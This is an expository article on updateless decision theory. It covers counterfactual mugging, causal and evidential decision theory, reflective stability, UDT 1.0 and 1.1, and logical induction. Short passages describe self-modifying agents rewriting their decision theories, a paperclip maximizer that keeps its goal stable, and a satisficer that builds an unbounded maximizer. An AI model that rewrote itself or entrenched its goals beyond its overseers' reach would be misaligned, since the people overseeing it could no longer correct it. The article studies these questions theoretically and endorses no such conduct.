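# Updateless decision theory under logical uncertainty, and whether agents that grow stay reflectively stable

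## Counterfactual mugging, commitments and reflective stability

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. An agent following this rule normally uses its latest probabilities, so anything it observes can change what it does next. Under updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent instead follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations, even when those observations make the plan look bad.

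That sounds perverse, but the case for it rests on a weakness in the usual practice. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, presents the theory as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, which means having desires that conflict over time. A person who sets an alarm in the evening and hits snooze in the morning is dynamically inconsistent. Unlike that person, a machine that can rewrite its own code could change, the night before, whatever would make it hit snooze. Whether such a machine would make itself updateless, and whether it would stay that way as it grew more capable, are hard questions once it is uncertain about mathematics as well as the world. But most of the ideas needed to address them already appear in a game with one coin.

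### A coin, a predictor and $100

The game comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Omega is honest and predicts very well. You learn all of this at once, together with the news that the coin has landed heads. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000. The smaller one leaves the argument as it was.)

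Look at the two possible plans from before the toss:

- Pay on heads: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450
- Refuse on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Before the coin toss, a contract that forced you to pay would have been worth up to $450 to you. After the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. You could have received the $1,000 only if the coin had landed the other way, so paying now won't get it for you.

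Nesov rules out the easy solutions. You hear about the game too late to sign a contract, and the offer will never recur, so you cannot pay to build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel branch of the universe in which another you collects the prize.

Paying can be the better plan even when the predictor is imperfect. If it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability *q*, then before the toss a payer expects 500*q* − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 55%. It matters more which predictors you are likely to meet. Readers of Nesov's post soon invented "No-mega", who rewards only people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega also gives $1,000, and appears in Omega's place with probability *p*, then planning to pay Omega is worth 450(1 − *p*) dollars and planning to refuse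 is worth 1,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. An agent that judges its plans from before the meeting must keep using that *p* even after it meets Omega and knows that No-mega did not come.

### Why the standard theories refuse, and what they would rather be

Philosophers mostly argue over two versions of expected utility theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what you should expect on learning that you do it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, puts both into one formula:

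EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · *u*(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, where *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values *w* and cr(*w* : *a*) is how strongly it believes in *w* on the supposition that it does *a*. This last term is an ordinary conditional probability in EDT, but is interpreted causally in CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes one way to compute the causal version, which is to draw a graph of what causes what, cut every link into the agent's action, set the action to *a*, and follow the consequences forward.

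The difference does not matter in counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen heads assigns zero probability to every tails world, so the $1,000 adds nothing to its expected utility, and it keeps its money under both theories.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you two boxes. One always holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent calculates an expected $990,000 from taking that box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes the one. A CDT agent reasons that the $1 million is already there or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. It therefore takes both, and usually gets $1,000.

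Suppose the CDT agent learns about the game a day before the predictor examines the agent's code, and can rewrite that code. Rewriting itself to take one box would cause the predictor to fill the box. By purely causal reasoning, the rewrite is worth about $979,000, so CDT implies that the agent should replace CDT.

Whether a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate depends on timing. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards it declines the same rewrite, because it now treats the copy's choice as causally separate from its own. Meacham makes a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction was made before the agent was born. A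 CDT agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself, because binding itself can't affect the prediction. The rewritten agent, often nicknamed "son of CDT", therefore handles predictions made after the rewrite well and earlier ones as badly as before.

EDT has a similar problem when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, a variant that Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper. An EDT agent that can see the contents learns nothing more about them from its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Before looking, the agent would gladly have committed to taking only the first box.

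### Judging whole policies by the prior

In all these cases the agent does badly because it chooses an action late, when it would have done better to choose a rule earlier. Soares and Fallenstein call such a rule a policy, which maps every observation the agent might make to an action. An updateless agent finds the policy that scores best by its prior, the probabilities it started from before making those observations, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it actually observes. An updateful agent takes the action that looks best given everything it has learned. In the mugging only two policies matter, "pay on heads" and "refuse on heads", and by the prior they score $450 and $0.

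An updateless agent still uses what it sees, although the name leads people to think otherwise. If it is rewarded for pressing the red button under red light and the blue button under blue light, it will press the right button each time, since that is the best policy. It learns the color but doesn't let the color change the standard by which it judges policies. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent choosing among policies can always pick one that imitates an updateful agent, whereas an updateful agent cannot imitate every policy. So the updateless agent never does worse when policies are judged by the prior, but a bad prior can rank them badly.

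The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an expected-utility maximizer who updates its beliefs in the usual Bayesian way never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The theorem assumes that the payoffs don't depend on how the agent would respond to the evidence. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption because Omega pays according to that response. An updateful EDT agent that had to answer Omega before seeing the coin would agree to pay on heads and would expect $450. If it will see the coin before answering, it will refuse to pay on heads, so its expectation before the look is zero.

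### Naive, sophisticated and resolute

Philosophers had terms for different ways of making choices over time long before Omega. Their stock example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three approaches. A naive chooser assumes that he can follow any path through the decision tree, so a naive Ulysses sails unbound, intending to sail on, and stays on the island until he dies. A sophisticated chooser plans backwards. He predicts what he will want at each later point, rules out the paths he would not follow, and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser, as Edward McClennen described him, adopts a plan and then carries it out because he adopted it.

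Suppose an agent hears of Omega's game in advance. A naive agent intends to pay, so it sees no need for a contract binding it to do so, but it refuses when the coin lands heads. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse, so it buys such a contract if one is for sale. If none is, it expects to refuse and does. Without a contract, both agents get nothing, because Omega predicted that they would refuse. A resolute agent pays when the coin lands heads, and its expected gain is $450.

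The parallel with Ulysses is imperfect, because the sirens change what he wants, while the coin changes only what you know. Resolute choice also differs from updateless choice, because a resolute agent keeps a plan it once made, and the agent in Nesov's problem never had a chance to make one. Meacham's cohesive decision theory covers this case by requiring agents to do what they *would have* bound themselves to do, judged by their initial beliefs and values, whether or not they ever thought about it. This is very close to updateless choice, and Meacham arrived at it from philosophy.

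A common argument for paying is that refusal is dynamically inconsistent. Sylvester Kollin objected that this is false in the standard sense, in which an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it adopts a plan and later departs from it. A sophisticated chooser never does this, because it adopts only plans it expects to carry out. It plans from the start to refuse Omega, and then refuses. Kollin is right, so the quickest argument for updatelessness fails.

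Dai replied with a different test, which is whether an agent able to adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated chooser is consistent but fails this test, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays.

Kollin suspected some advocates of updatelessness of begging the question when they criticize sophisticated choice as unstable, since they define a stable theory as one that always acts as its resolute version would. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, goes further and draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On that view, you now and you tomorrow are no more a single decision-maker than you and a neighbor are, and an agent that has seen heads has no obligation to its earlier self, which had not.

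Another defence of the refuser comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who held that a theory is not at fault if it goes wrong only for agents who cannot bind themselves, since those agents merely lack a useful ability. Meacham replies that a case in which the agent can bind itself is a different case, and good results in it do not excuse bad results when the agent cannot. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody excuses a decision theory for failing everyone who is not omniscient. The reply seems sound, though it won't persuade someone who sees nothing bad in refusing.

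For a person, the dispute may well end there, as a clash between the standpoints before and after the toss. Software that can edit itself also raises a factual question. If such an agent would replace its decision theory whenever it could, anyone predicting its behavior needs to know what it would replace the theory with, whichever standpoint they favor.

### Theories that recommend themselves

The idea behind Dai's test goes back at least to 1982, when Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can apply a theory to the choice among theories. Meacham made this idea precise using comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A theory is self-recommending, relative to some beliefs and values, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

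An agent can fail this test through no fault of its decision theory. If you know that a coin landed heads and that you will forget this before you can bet, you would rather your later self always bet on heads than follow any sensible theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their values and follow the theory without slips. Even then, EDT fails on the transparent boxes, and CDT fails on Meacham's puzzle about Eve. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many shrinking pieces, worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so a CDT agent takes them all and ends at −9. By CDT's own measure, a strategy of taking only the first hundred is far better.

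Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a decision theory cannot be correct if it judges its own use impermissible. If it were correct, all its verdicts about what is permissible would be true, including that one. But it can hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all true. In this draft, Pettigrew found that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory passes this test, while Lara Buchak's risk-weighted alternative and nearly all the rules for agents with imprecise probabilities fail it. In the published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek are less critical of the rules for imprecise probabilities, and write that the popular ones "never straightforwardly undermine themselves".

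Savage's success is consistent with Meacham, because Savage's version assumes that the state of the world is independent of the option you choose, which rules out predictors like Omega.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Pettigrew gives the example of a theory that permits everything, which therefore permits itself but is plainly wrong. A 2025 University of Oxford lecture handout describes a less trivial case, a very risk-averse agent that one sequence of bets can exploit. The agent still ranks its own way of choosing above the alternatives when it considers another sequence, where by its own standards it does well enough to make up for the loss.

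### Approving of a successor, and approving of nothing else

Self-recommendation only requires that a theory be among the options it permits. That is a weak guarantee for an agent that may rewrite itself many times. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky draws the distinction that the rest of this literature relies on. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of a successor built the same way as itself. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it approves only of successors that are like it in that respect.

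Yudkowsky's example is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the agent is choosing what to build. Another satisficer would bring about 60, and a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility, would bring about 90. Both meet the threshold. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept building another satisficer. But being a satisficer is not reflectively stable, because nothing in how the agent chooses favors a satisficer over a maximizer. Over a long series of rewrites, the property could vanish at any step without any agent making what it would consider a mistake. Research on "tiling" agents looks for conditions under which a property survives such a series.

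The words "in some regard" matter because an agent can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. A CDT agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem changes its decision theory but keeps its goal, since it makes the change to get more of the money it already wanted. Evidence that an agent would revise its decision theory is therefore not evidence that it would revise its goal.

Reflective stability also doesn't make an agent's goals good. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that values only paperclips. It builds another paperclip maximizer because it expects a successor with different goals to make fewer paperclips. Its goal is reflectively stable, which makes things worse for everyone else. Instability isn't generally safer, since a satisficer that might have stopped at a good enough outcome can build a maximizer that won't stop there.

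## Two versions of updateless decision theory

Whether an agent would keep updateless decision theory depends on exactly what the theory computes. An agent told to "follow the plan that looked best beforehand" could choose the whole plan at once or work out only the part it needs now. Wei Dai's original theory from August 2009, now called UDT 1.0, works out only the part the agent needs. Dai's correction of February 2010, now called UDT 1.1, chooses the whole plan. Agents using either version pay in counterfactual mugging, but the two versions can lead to different choices when an agent has to coordinate with itself.

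### A program that asks what its output changes

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) was partly an attempt to reconstruct the "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had been discussing on LessWrong but had not published. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, and combined ideas from the forum with a few new ones.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains everything the AI remembers and senses, and must return an output Y. If S returned Y on input X, any program that calls S with X would receive Y, and so would any program that calls a different algorithm that always gives the same outputs as S. An algorithm that predicts S perfectly is of this kind, so Omega's prediction depends on what S returns even though S has no causal influence on it. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S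 running somewhere inside it, and treats the AI's preferences as preferences about how such programs run.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

EU(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · U(*E*)

*E* is a list of histories, one for each program the agent cares about, and the sum runs over all such lists. U(*E*) is how much the agent values those histories. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would have those histories if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. The algorithm computes EU(*Y*) for every possible output *Y* and returns the one with the highest EU.

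Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and left it as a placeholder, because nobody had a good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. Suppose for now that M is always right about mathematics, except that it can't predict what S will decide.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent cares about two runs of one program, one for each side of the coin. If S pays on the input "heads", the agent ends up with $100 less in the heads run and $1,000 more in the tails run, so the average gain is again $450.

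The algorithm never sets the probability of tails to zero. It can ignore a program that does not depend on S's answer to the current input, because such a program contributes the same amount to every option. The tails run never calls S on "heads" to make a payment, but it contains Omega's prediction of what S would do on "heads", so it still counts.

Sources differ on who invented the theory. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Dai and Nesov as coinventors, while the LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* names only Dai. Yudkowsky for a while called it "Nesov-Dai decision theory". Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* already compared paying and refusing by their value before the coin toss. In 2009 discussions, Nesov described the idea as choosing a whole policy, but he thought this description rather empty because it makes an agent reflectively consistent almost by definition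 without explaining how to find the policy. Dai contributed a procedure for finding one, although the first version found it one action at a time.

### UDT 1.0

Later writers use a more compact notation. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) state UDT 1.0 in a form that amounts to this:

π∗(*o*) = the action *a* that maximizes E[*u* | π∗(*o*) = *a*]

Here *o* is the agent's current observation, which includes its memories, and *a* ranges over the actions available to it. π∗ is the agent's own policy, so π∗(*o*) is the action it takes on observing *o*. *u* is the agent's utility, and E[*u* | …] is its expected utility under its prior, supposing that the statement after the bar is true.

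An EDT agent maximizes E[*u* | *o*, *a*], supposing that it has observed *o* and that it does *a*. UDT 1.0 drops the first supposition and slightly changes the second, from "I do *a*" to "my policy responds to *o* with *a*." The new supposition can be true in worlds where *o* never happens, whereas "I do *a*" is true only in worlds where the agent gets to act. On tails, Omega predicts how the agent's policy responds to heads, so supposing that the policy pays on heads raises the agent's expected utility on tails. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian weighing the welfare of several people, except that the people are the agent's possible selves. The self that sees heads gives up $100 because the self that sees tails gains ten times as much.

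The formula defines π∗ in terms of itself. A program can handle this apparent circularity by containing a description of its own code, a trick known as a quine. The agent must also be unsure what its policy is, because if it knew, supposing that it acted differently would mean supposing a contradiction. This is why M could not give the agent knowledge of every mathematical fact, which would include its own program's output. Reasoning about outputs that a program will not give is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals. Functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, also faces this problem.

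### Two buttons and an erased memory

Uncertainty about its own policy is what gets UDT 1.0 into trouble. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must choose between a green button and a red one. After it has pressed one, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout:

| First press | Second press | Payoff |
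|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

The agent should obviously press green twice. But UDT 1.0 never compares the four rows. In the second round it considers only how to respond to the observation "second round", and relies on its prior for a guess about the first. Let *r* be the probability that it pressed red the first time, and suppose this guess doesn't depend on what it does now. Its options are then worth:

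- Press green: (1 − *r*) × $10
- Press red: *r* × $5

Red is better whenever *r* is above 2/3. If the agent is 90% sure that it pressed red before, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. In the first round, it reasons the same way about the second. An agent that expects itself to press red does so twice and earns $5. Because its expectation was accurate, experience would give the agent no reason to revise it. Changing only one press would reduce the payoff to zero.

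Noticing that the same program makes both choices would help the agent if its prior linked them closely enough. Red is better only if 5 × P(red first | red now) exceeds 10 × P(green first | green now). If the agent is certain that its two presses match, both probabilities are 1 and green is better. But the agent observes something different in each round, and a program can respond differently to different inputs, so UDT 1.0 doesn't require the prior to link the two choices. Demski and colleagues note that the problem disappears if nobody tells the agent which round it is in. Both presses would then be responses to the same observation, so supposing green for one would mean supposing green for both.

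The other self may be only a simulation. In an example on the LessWrong page, someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, would have chosen differently. UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if its prior gives more than a 2/3 chance that the simulated twin does. The agent would get $10 more if both chose $20, but it can't recognize this loss if it trusts its prior about its twin.

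### UDT 1.1

Dai had assumed that if an agent takes account of the logical links between different instances of itself, choosing the best action each time should add up to the best overall strategy. Dai (2010), in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, gave an apparent counterexample. Two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs, and do best if they give different outputs. Believing that identical agents act alike doesn't help them do this, and could even hurt. UDT 1.0 could still succeed if its prior happened to contain the right expectations about the other copy, but the theory gives no procedure for including them.

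The correction is to set the input aside at first and choose a whole policy by the prior:

π∗ = the policy π that maximizes E[*u* | π∗ = π]

The symbols mean what they did before, except that the agent now supposes an entire policy instead of a single response. It therefore no longer needs its prior to predict its own behavior. In the button game, the agent compares the four rows of the table directly and presses green twice, whatever it previously expected itself to do. In the problem with the coin and the simulated twin, it always takes the $20.

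Dai's two copies must also break a tie between two equally good policies. The first copy can choose A and the second B, or the other way round. As McAllister points out, the maximization in UDT 1.1 does not depend on the input. Both copies therefore run the same calculation, break the tie the same way, and arrive at the same policy. Each then follows the part of the policy for its own input. This relies on the copies sharing source code and preferences, as they do in the case Dai's correction addressed. It does not explain how an agent should coordinate with agents built differently.

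Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing policies to the philosophers David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who in 2004 applied it to a decision with infinitely many steps. They regard the second insight in Dai's theory as the idea that an agent should evaluate the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs, and not just its own physical act. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering this independently.

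UDT 1.1 better specifies what an ideal updateless agent should do, but it is infeasible to implement. Suppose an agent receives ten yes-or-no signals and must then choose between two actions. There are 1,024 possible sequences of signals, so UDT 1.1 must choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits, while UDT 1.0 compares only two actions after the sequence it receives. Demski and colleagues prefer to study UDT 1.0 because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. However, their stability proofs for UDT 1.0 have to rule out failures like the red button by assumption, because such failures would give the agent a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. UDT2, a later proposal, chooses a policy early but leaves some of the computation for afterwards.

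### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

Updateless agents still use what they see, even though in the examples so far it helps to ignore an observation. Dai included an example in which an updateless agent agrees with a Bayesian. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn, so confident mistakes lower its score a lot.

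A Bayesian gives red a probability of ½ before the first draw and 4/9 after a red ball, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. The updateless AI never revises its prior over the orders in which the balls could come out. It looks for the function from histories to predictions with the best average score over all those orders. Its prediction after "red" affects its score only in orders that start with a red ball. Red comes next in 4/9 of those, and with a logarithmic score the best prediction is the true proportion. So the best function also returns 4/9, and it matches the Bayesian's answer after every other history.

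Demski and colleagues give a general condition for this. Let φ be the supposition that the agent responds to observation *o*₁ with action *a*. If exactly one of several observations will occur, the expected utility splits into branches:

E[*u* | φ] = Σ p(*o* | φ) · E[*u* | φ, *o*]

The sum runs over the possible observations, and p(*o* | φ) is the prior probability of each, given φ. Suppose the choice of *a* has almost no effect on the probability of any observation or on the expected utility in branches other than *o*₁. Then every term except the *o*₁ term is nearly constant, and the *o*₁ term is largest when E[*u* | φ, *o*₁] is largest. An updateful agent would maximize that same quantity, so an updateless agent acts updatefully unless its prior gives it a reason not to.

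Counterfactual mugging fails the condition because paying on heads changes what happens on tails. Blackmail fails it because the agent's policy affects whether it is blackmailed at all. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an updateful CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. But a policy of paying leads the researcher to release the virus, while an agent whose policy is to refuse will probably never face the demand.

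Refusing isn't always right, because the researcher may make mistakes. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy only if the researcher releases the virus against refusers less than two-thirds as often as against payers. An updateless agent might judge from its prior that this researcher attacks everyone, and it would then pay like anyone else.

The LessWrong page applies the same reasoning to threats. Alice warns Bob that she will beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under standard game theory, it is now irrational for her to carry out the threat if doing so would leave her worse off, even though Bob would not have stolen from someone certain to retaliate. An updateless Alice carries it out if, under her prior, people rarely steal from those who retaliate, because she would then rarely have to do so.

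According to Arbital, an updateful timeless agent can expect to do well in problems where its payoff depends only on how it behaves given what it actually observes. An updateless agent can also handle problems where the payoff depends on how it would have behaved if it had observed something else.

### A mugging with demonstration flips

An agent can be updateful about one piece of evidence and updateless about another in the same problem. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which the coin is biased. The prior treats every bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega lets you watch some demonstration flips. The coin then lands heads, and Omega asks for $100, with the usual $1,000 for predicted payers on tails. (Their own stakes are $10 and $100, which give the same results.)

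Everything depends on which prediction Omega makes. In version A, it predicts what you would do after the demonstration flips you actually saw. Let *h* be the probability of heads on the final flip, given those demonstration flips. Then a policy of paying after that sequence is worth

*h* × (−$100) + (1 − *h*) × $1,000 = $1,000 − $1,100*h*

in the worlds where the sequence occurs, and has no effect anywhere else. Refusing is worth nothing, so you should pay if *h* is below 1,000/1,100, or 10/11.

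With a uniform prior over the bias, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* flips is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If you watch ten flips and nine are heads, *h* is 10/12, or about 83%, and you should pay. If all ten are heads, *h* is 11/12, or about 92%, and you should refuse. After a hundred flips you should refuse if at least 92 were heads.

Here the agent updates on the demonstration flips as usual but chooses updatelessly about the last one. If it also updated on the last flip, it would know that the coin had landed heads and would refuse in every case.

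In version B, if the coin lands tails, Omega pays the $1,000 with a probability equal to your chance of paying, averaged over all the sequences you might have seen rather than just the flips you saw. Suppose it weights each sequence by its prior probability, *p*. Agreeing to pay after one more of these sequences then raises Omega's chance of paying on tails by *p*. Since tails has a prior probability of ½, that is worth *p* × $500. Your expected cost is *p* × *h* × $100, which is at most *p* × $100. So you should pay after every sequence, even a thousand heads in a row.

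Demski and colleagues go further and call the demonstration flips irrelevant in version B, treating the final flip as if the coin were fair. With these stakes the verdict is the same. But whether the flips are irrelevant depends on how Omega averages over the sequences. If it weights each sequence by how likely you would be to see it in a game that ends in heads, the flips don't matter, and you should pay whenever the prize is larger than the payment. If it uses prior probabilities, the flips can still matter when the prize is smaller. With a prize of $150, agreeing to pay after a given sequence is worth *p* × $75 and costs *p* × *h* × $100, so you should refuse once *h* passes 75%.

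In practice you might not know which version you were playing. With the $1,000 prize and the plain prior weights, paying after ten heads in a row loses about $8 on average in version A and gains about $408 in version B. Paying is therefore the better policy if your prior gives version B more than a 2% chance. If that chance is above 20%, paying is better however many heads you have seen.

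## What changes when the agent is unsure about mathematics

Both versions of updateless decision theory need probabilities for mathematical facts, and Dai's "mathematical intuition" was only a placeholder for them. The examples so far worked because the agent knew all of mathematics apart from its own choices. Real agents learn mathematics by computing, and an agent that computes too much before choosing a policy can reject the policy it would have wanted to keep.

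### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $1,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Omega now tells you that the digit is even and asks for the money. Vladimir Slepnev posed a version of this in 2012, with a binary digit and a prize of $10,000, to simplify a problem of Dai's.

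*Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a post on designing priors for such cases, compares two updateless agents that face Slepnev's problem. A "dumb" agent has never worked out the digit and gives each parity a probability of ½. With the stakes used here, it calculates that the policy of paying has an expected value of $450, the same as with the coin, so it pays. A "smart" agent already knew the digit when it started evaluating policies. It calculates that paying has a value of −$100, so it refuses. The two agents follow the same decision theory and differ only in how much arithmetic their priors contain.

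An agent that proves theorems as it goes starts as the dumb agent and becomes the smart one. Beforehand, it would rewrite itself if it could, to stop its own proofs from changing how it judges policies, so it fails Dai's test. The post concludes that an agent should be logically updateless, meaning updateless about the results of computations as well as about observations.

That is much harder to arrange than ignoring a coin. An agent learns how a coin landed by looking at it, so it can score all its policies first. But it may learn the digit while scoring them. To work out what a policy leads to, the agent has to reason about Omega's program, and the theorem prover it uses for this may settle the millionth digit along the way. The value of paying then drops from $450 to −$100 before the agent has finished scoring. Forbidding the agent to compute that digit would not help much, because the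 digit follows from other facts that the agent may need, and forbidding all computation would leave it unable to score policies.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* relays another argument for paying, from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Omega has to simulate you to predict you, so when you seem to find that the digit is even, you may be inside the simulation, where Omega has tampered with your arithmetic. If you are real, you want to keep the $100, but if you are simulated, you want to pay so that the real you gets the prize. You can't tell which you are, so you should follow the policy you would have endorsed in advance. The post also raises the important question of how far the argument depends on the details of Omega's simulation.

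*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists logical updatelessness among the major open problems in decision theory. Dai's theory is thoroughly Bayesian, but the best available account of logical uncertainty is much less so.

### Prices on theorems

Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be unsure about arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

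Their alternative treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover working from fixed axioms publishes a growing list of proofs.

Traders bet against these prices. A trader is a strategy that decides each day what to buy and sell. The theory considers only efficient traders, whose computing time for day *n*'s trades grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular limit isn't crucial.

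A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. The possible losses and winnings are calculated by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the theorems published so far do not rule out. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Standard arguments for probability theory require that no bookmaker can be sure of taking your money, whereas logical induction requires protection only from bookmakers who calculate quickly.

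If the price of a share in "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for very large *n*, a trader could sell one share in each such statement without knowing any of the digits. About nine sales in ten would earn 20 cents and the rest would lose 80 cents, for an average gain of 10 cents a share. If the trader kept its outstanding bets small enough, its winnings would grow without limit as the proofs came in, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 20 cents. Unless there is some quick way to predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

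Other traders correct other kinds of mistakes in the prices. If a program can return only one number for a given input, then "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" can't both be true. A trader can exploit this by selling both whenever their prices add up to more than $1. The inductor thus learns to price the two claims consistently well before anyone has run the program.

To build an inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues use the fact that for any given trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and then posts prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. They proved that these prices satisfy the criterion. They acknowledge that the algorithm wastes computing power, that its guarantees concern the long run and come with poor bounds on how long that is, and that it forms beliefs without making decisions.

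### Early beliefs are almost arbitrary

An updateless agent needs a prior, but a logical inductor's prices change from day to day. If the agent takes its prior from a late day, those prices may already reflect the millionth digit, and the agent refuses to pay. If it takes its prior from an early day, it relies on prices that the theory barely constrains. Garrabrant and colleagues show that arbitrarily changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor.

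So one inductor might start by pricing "the millionth digit is even" at 50 cents and another at 95. An agent that takes its prior from the first inductor values paying at 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so it pays. With the second, paying is worth 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45, and the agent refuses. The agents decide differently only because their inductors started with different prices. A mistaken prior loses some money in a mugging, but it can do far more harm if the agent never stops judging policies by it.

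Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, but this doesn't settle whether an agent should wait to decide. The early agent fully expects its later self to be right about the digit, but doesn't want it to act on that knowledge, because Omega pays according to what the later self would do. Good's theorem failed with the coin for the same reason. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which an inductor that has run only briefly picks the policy, and the policy specifies how to use what a longer-running one finds out.

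### What counts as an observation

Seeing a coin is a single event, but an agent learns something at every step of its thinking. We therefore have to define what a logically updateless agent observes before we can define what it ignores.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* treats proofs as the agent's observations. The agent's prior covers "impossible possible worlds", in which arithmetic gives different results, but it can't give every statement a probability of ½. For example, exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to "the digit is 9" is true. Probabilities of ½ would add up to 5, but an agent that has proved that exactly one of the statements is true should give them probabilities that add up to 1. The post requires a prior that does this whenever it is conditioned on the existence of such a proof.

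The agent conditions on "there is a proof that exactly one of these is true" rather than directly on "exactly one of these is true", so a proof found by its own theorem prover has the same effect as one found by another computer known to run the same logic. In earlier designs the two could have different effects, which Paul Christiano called the paradox of ignorance. An updateless agent that judged proofs by its prior would want to remove any other rule for judging them that it found built into itself.

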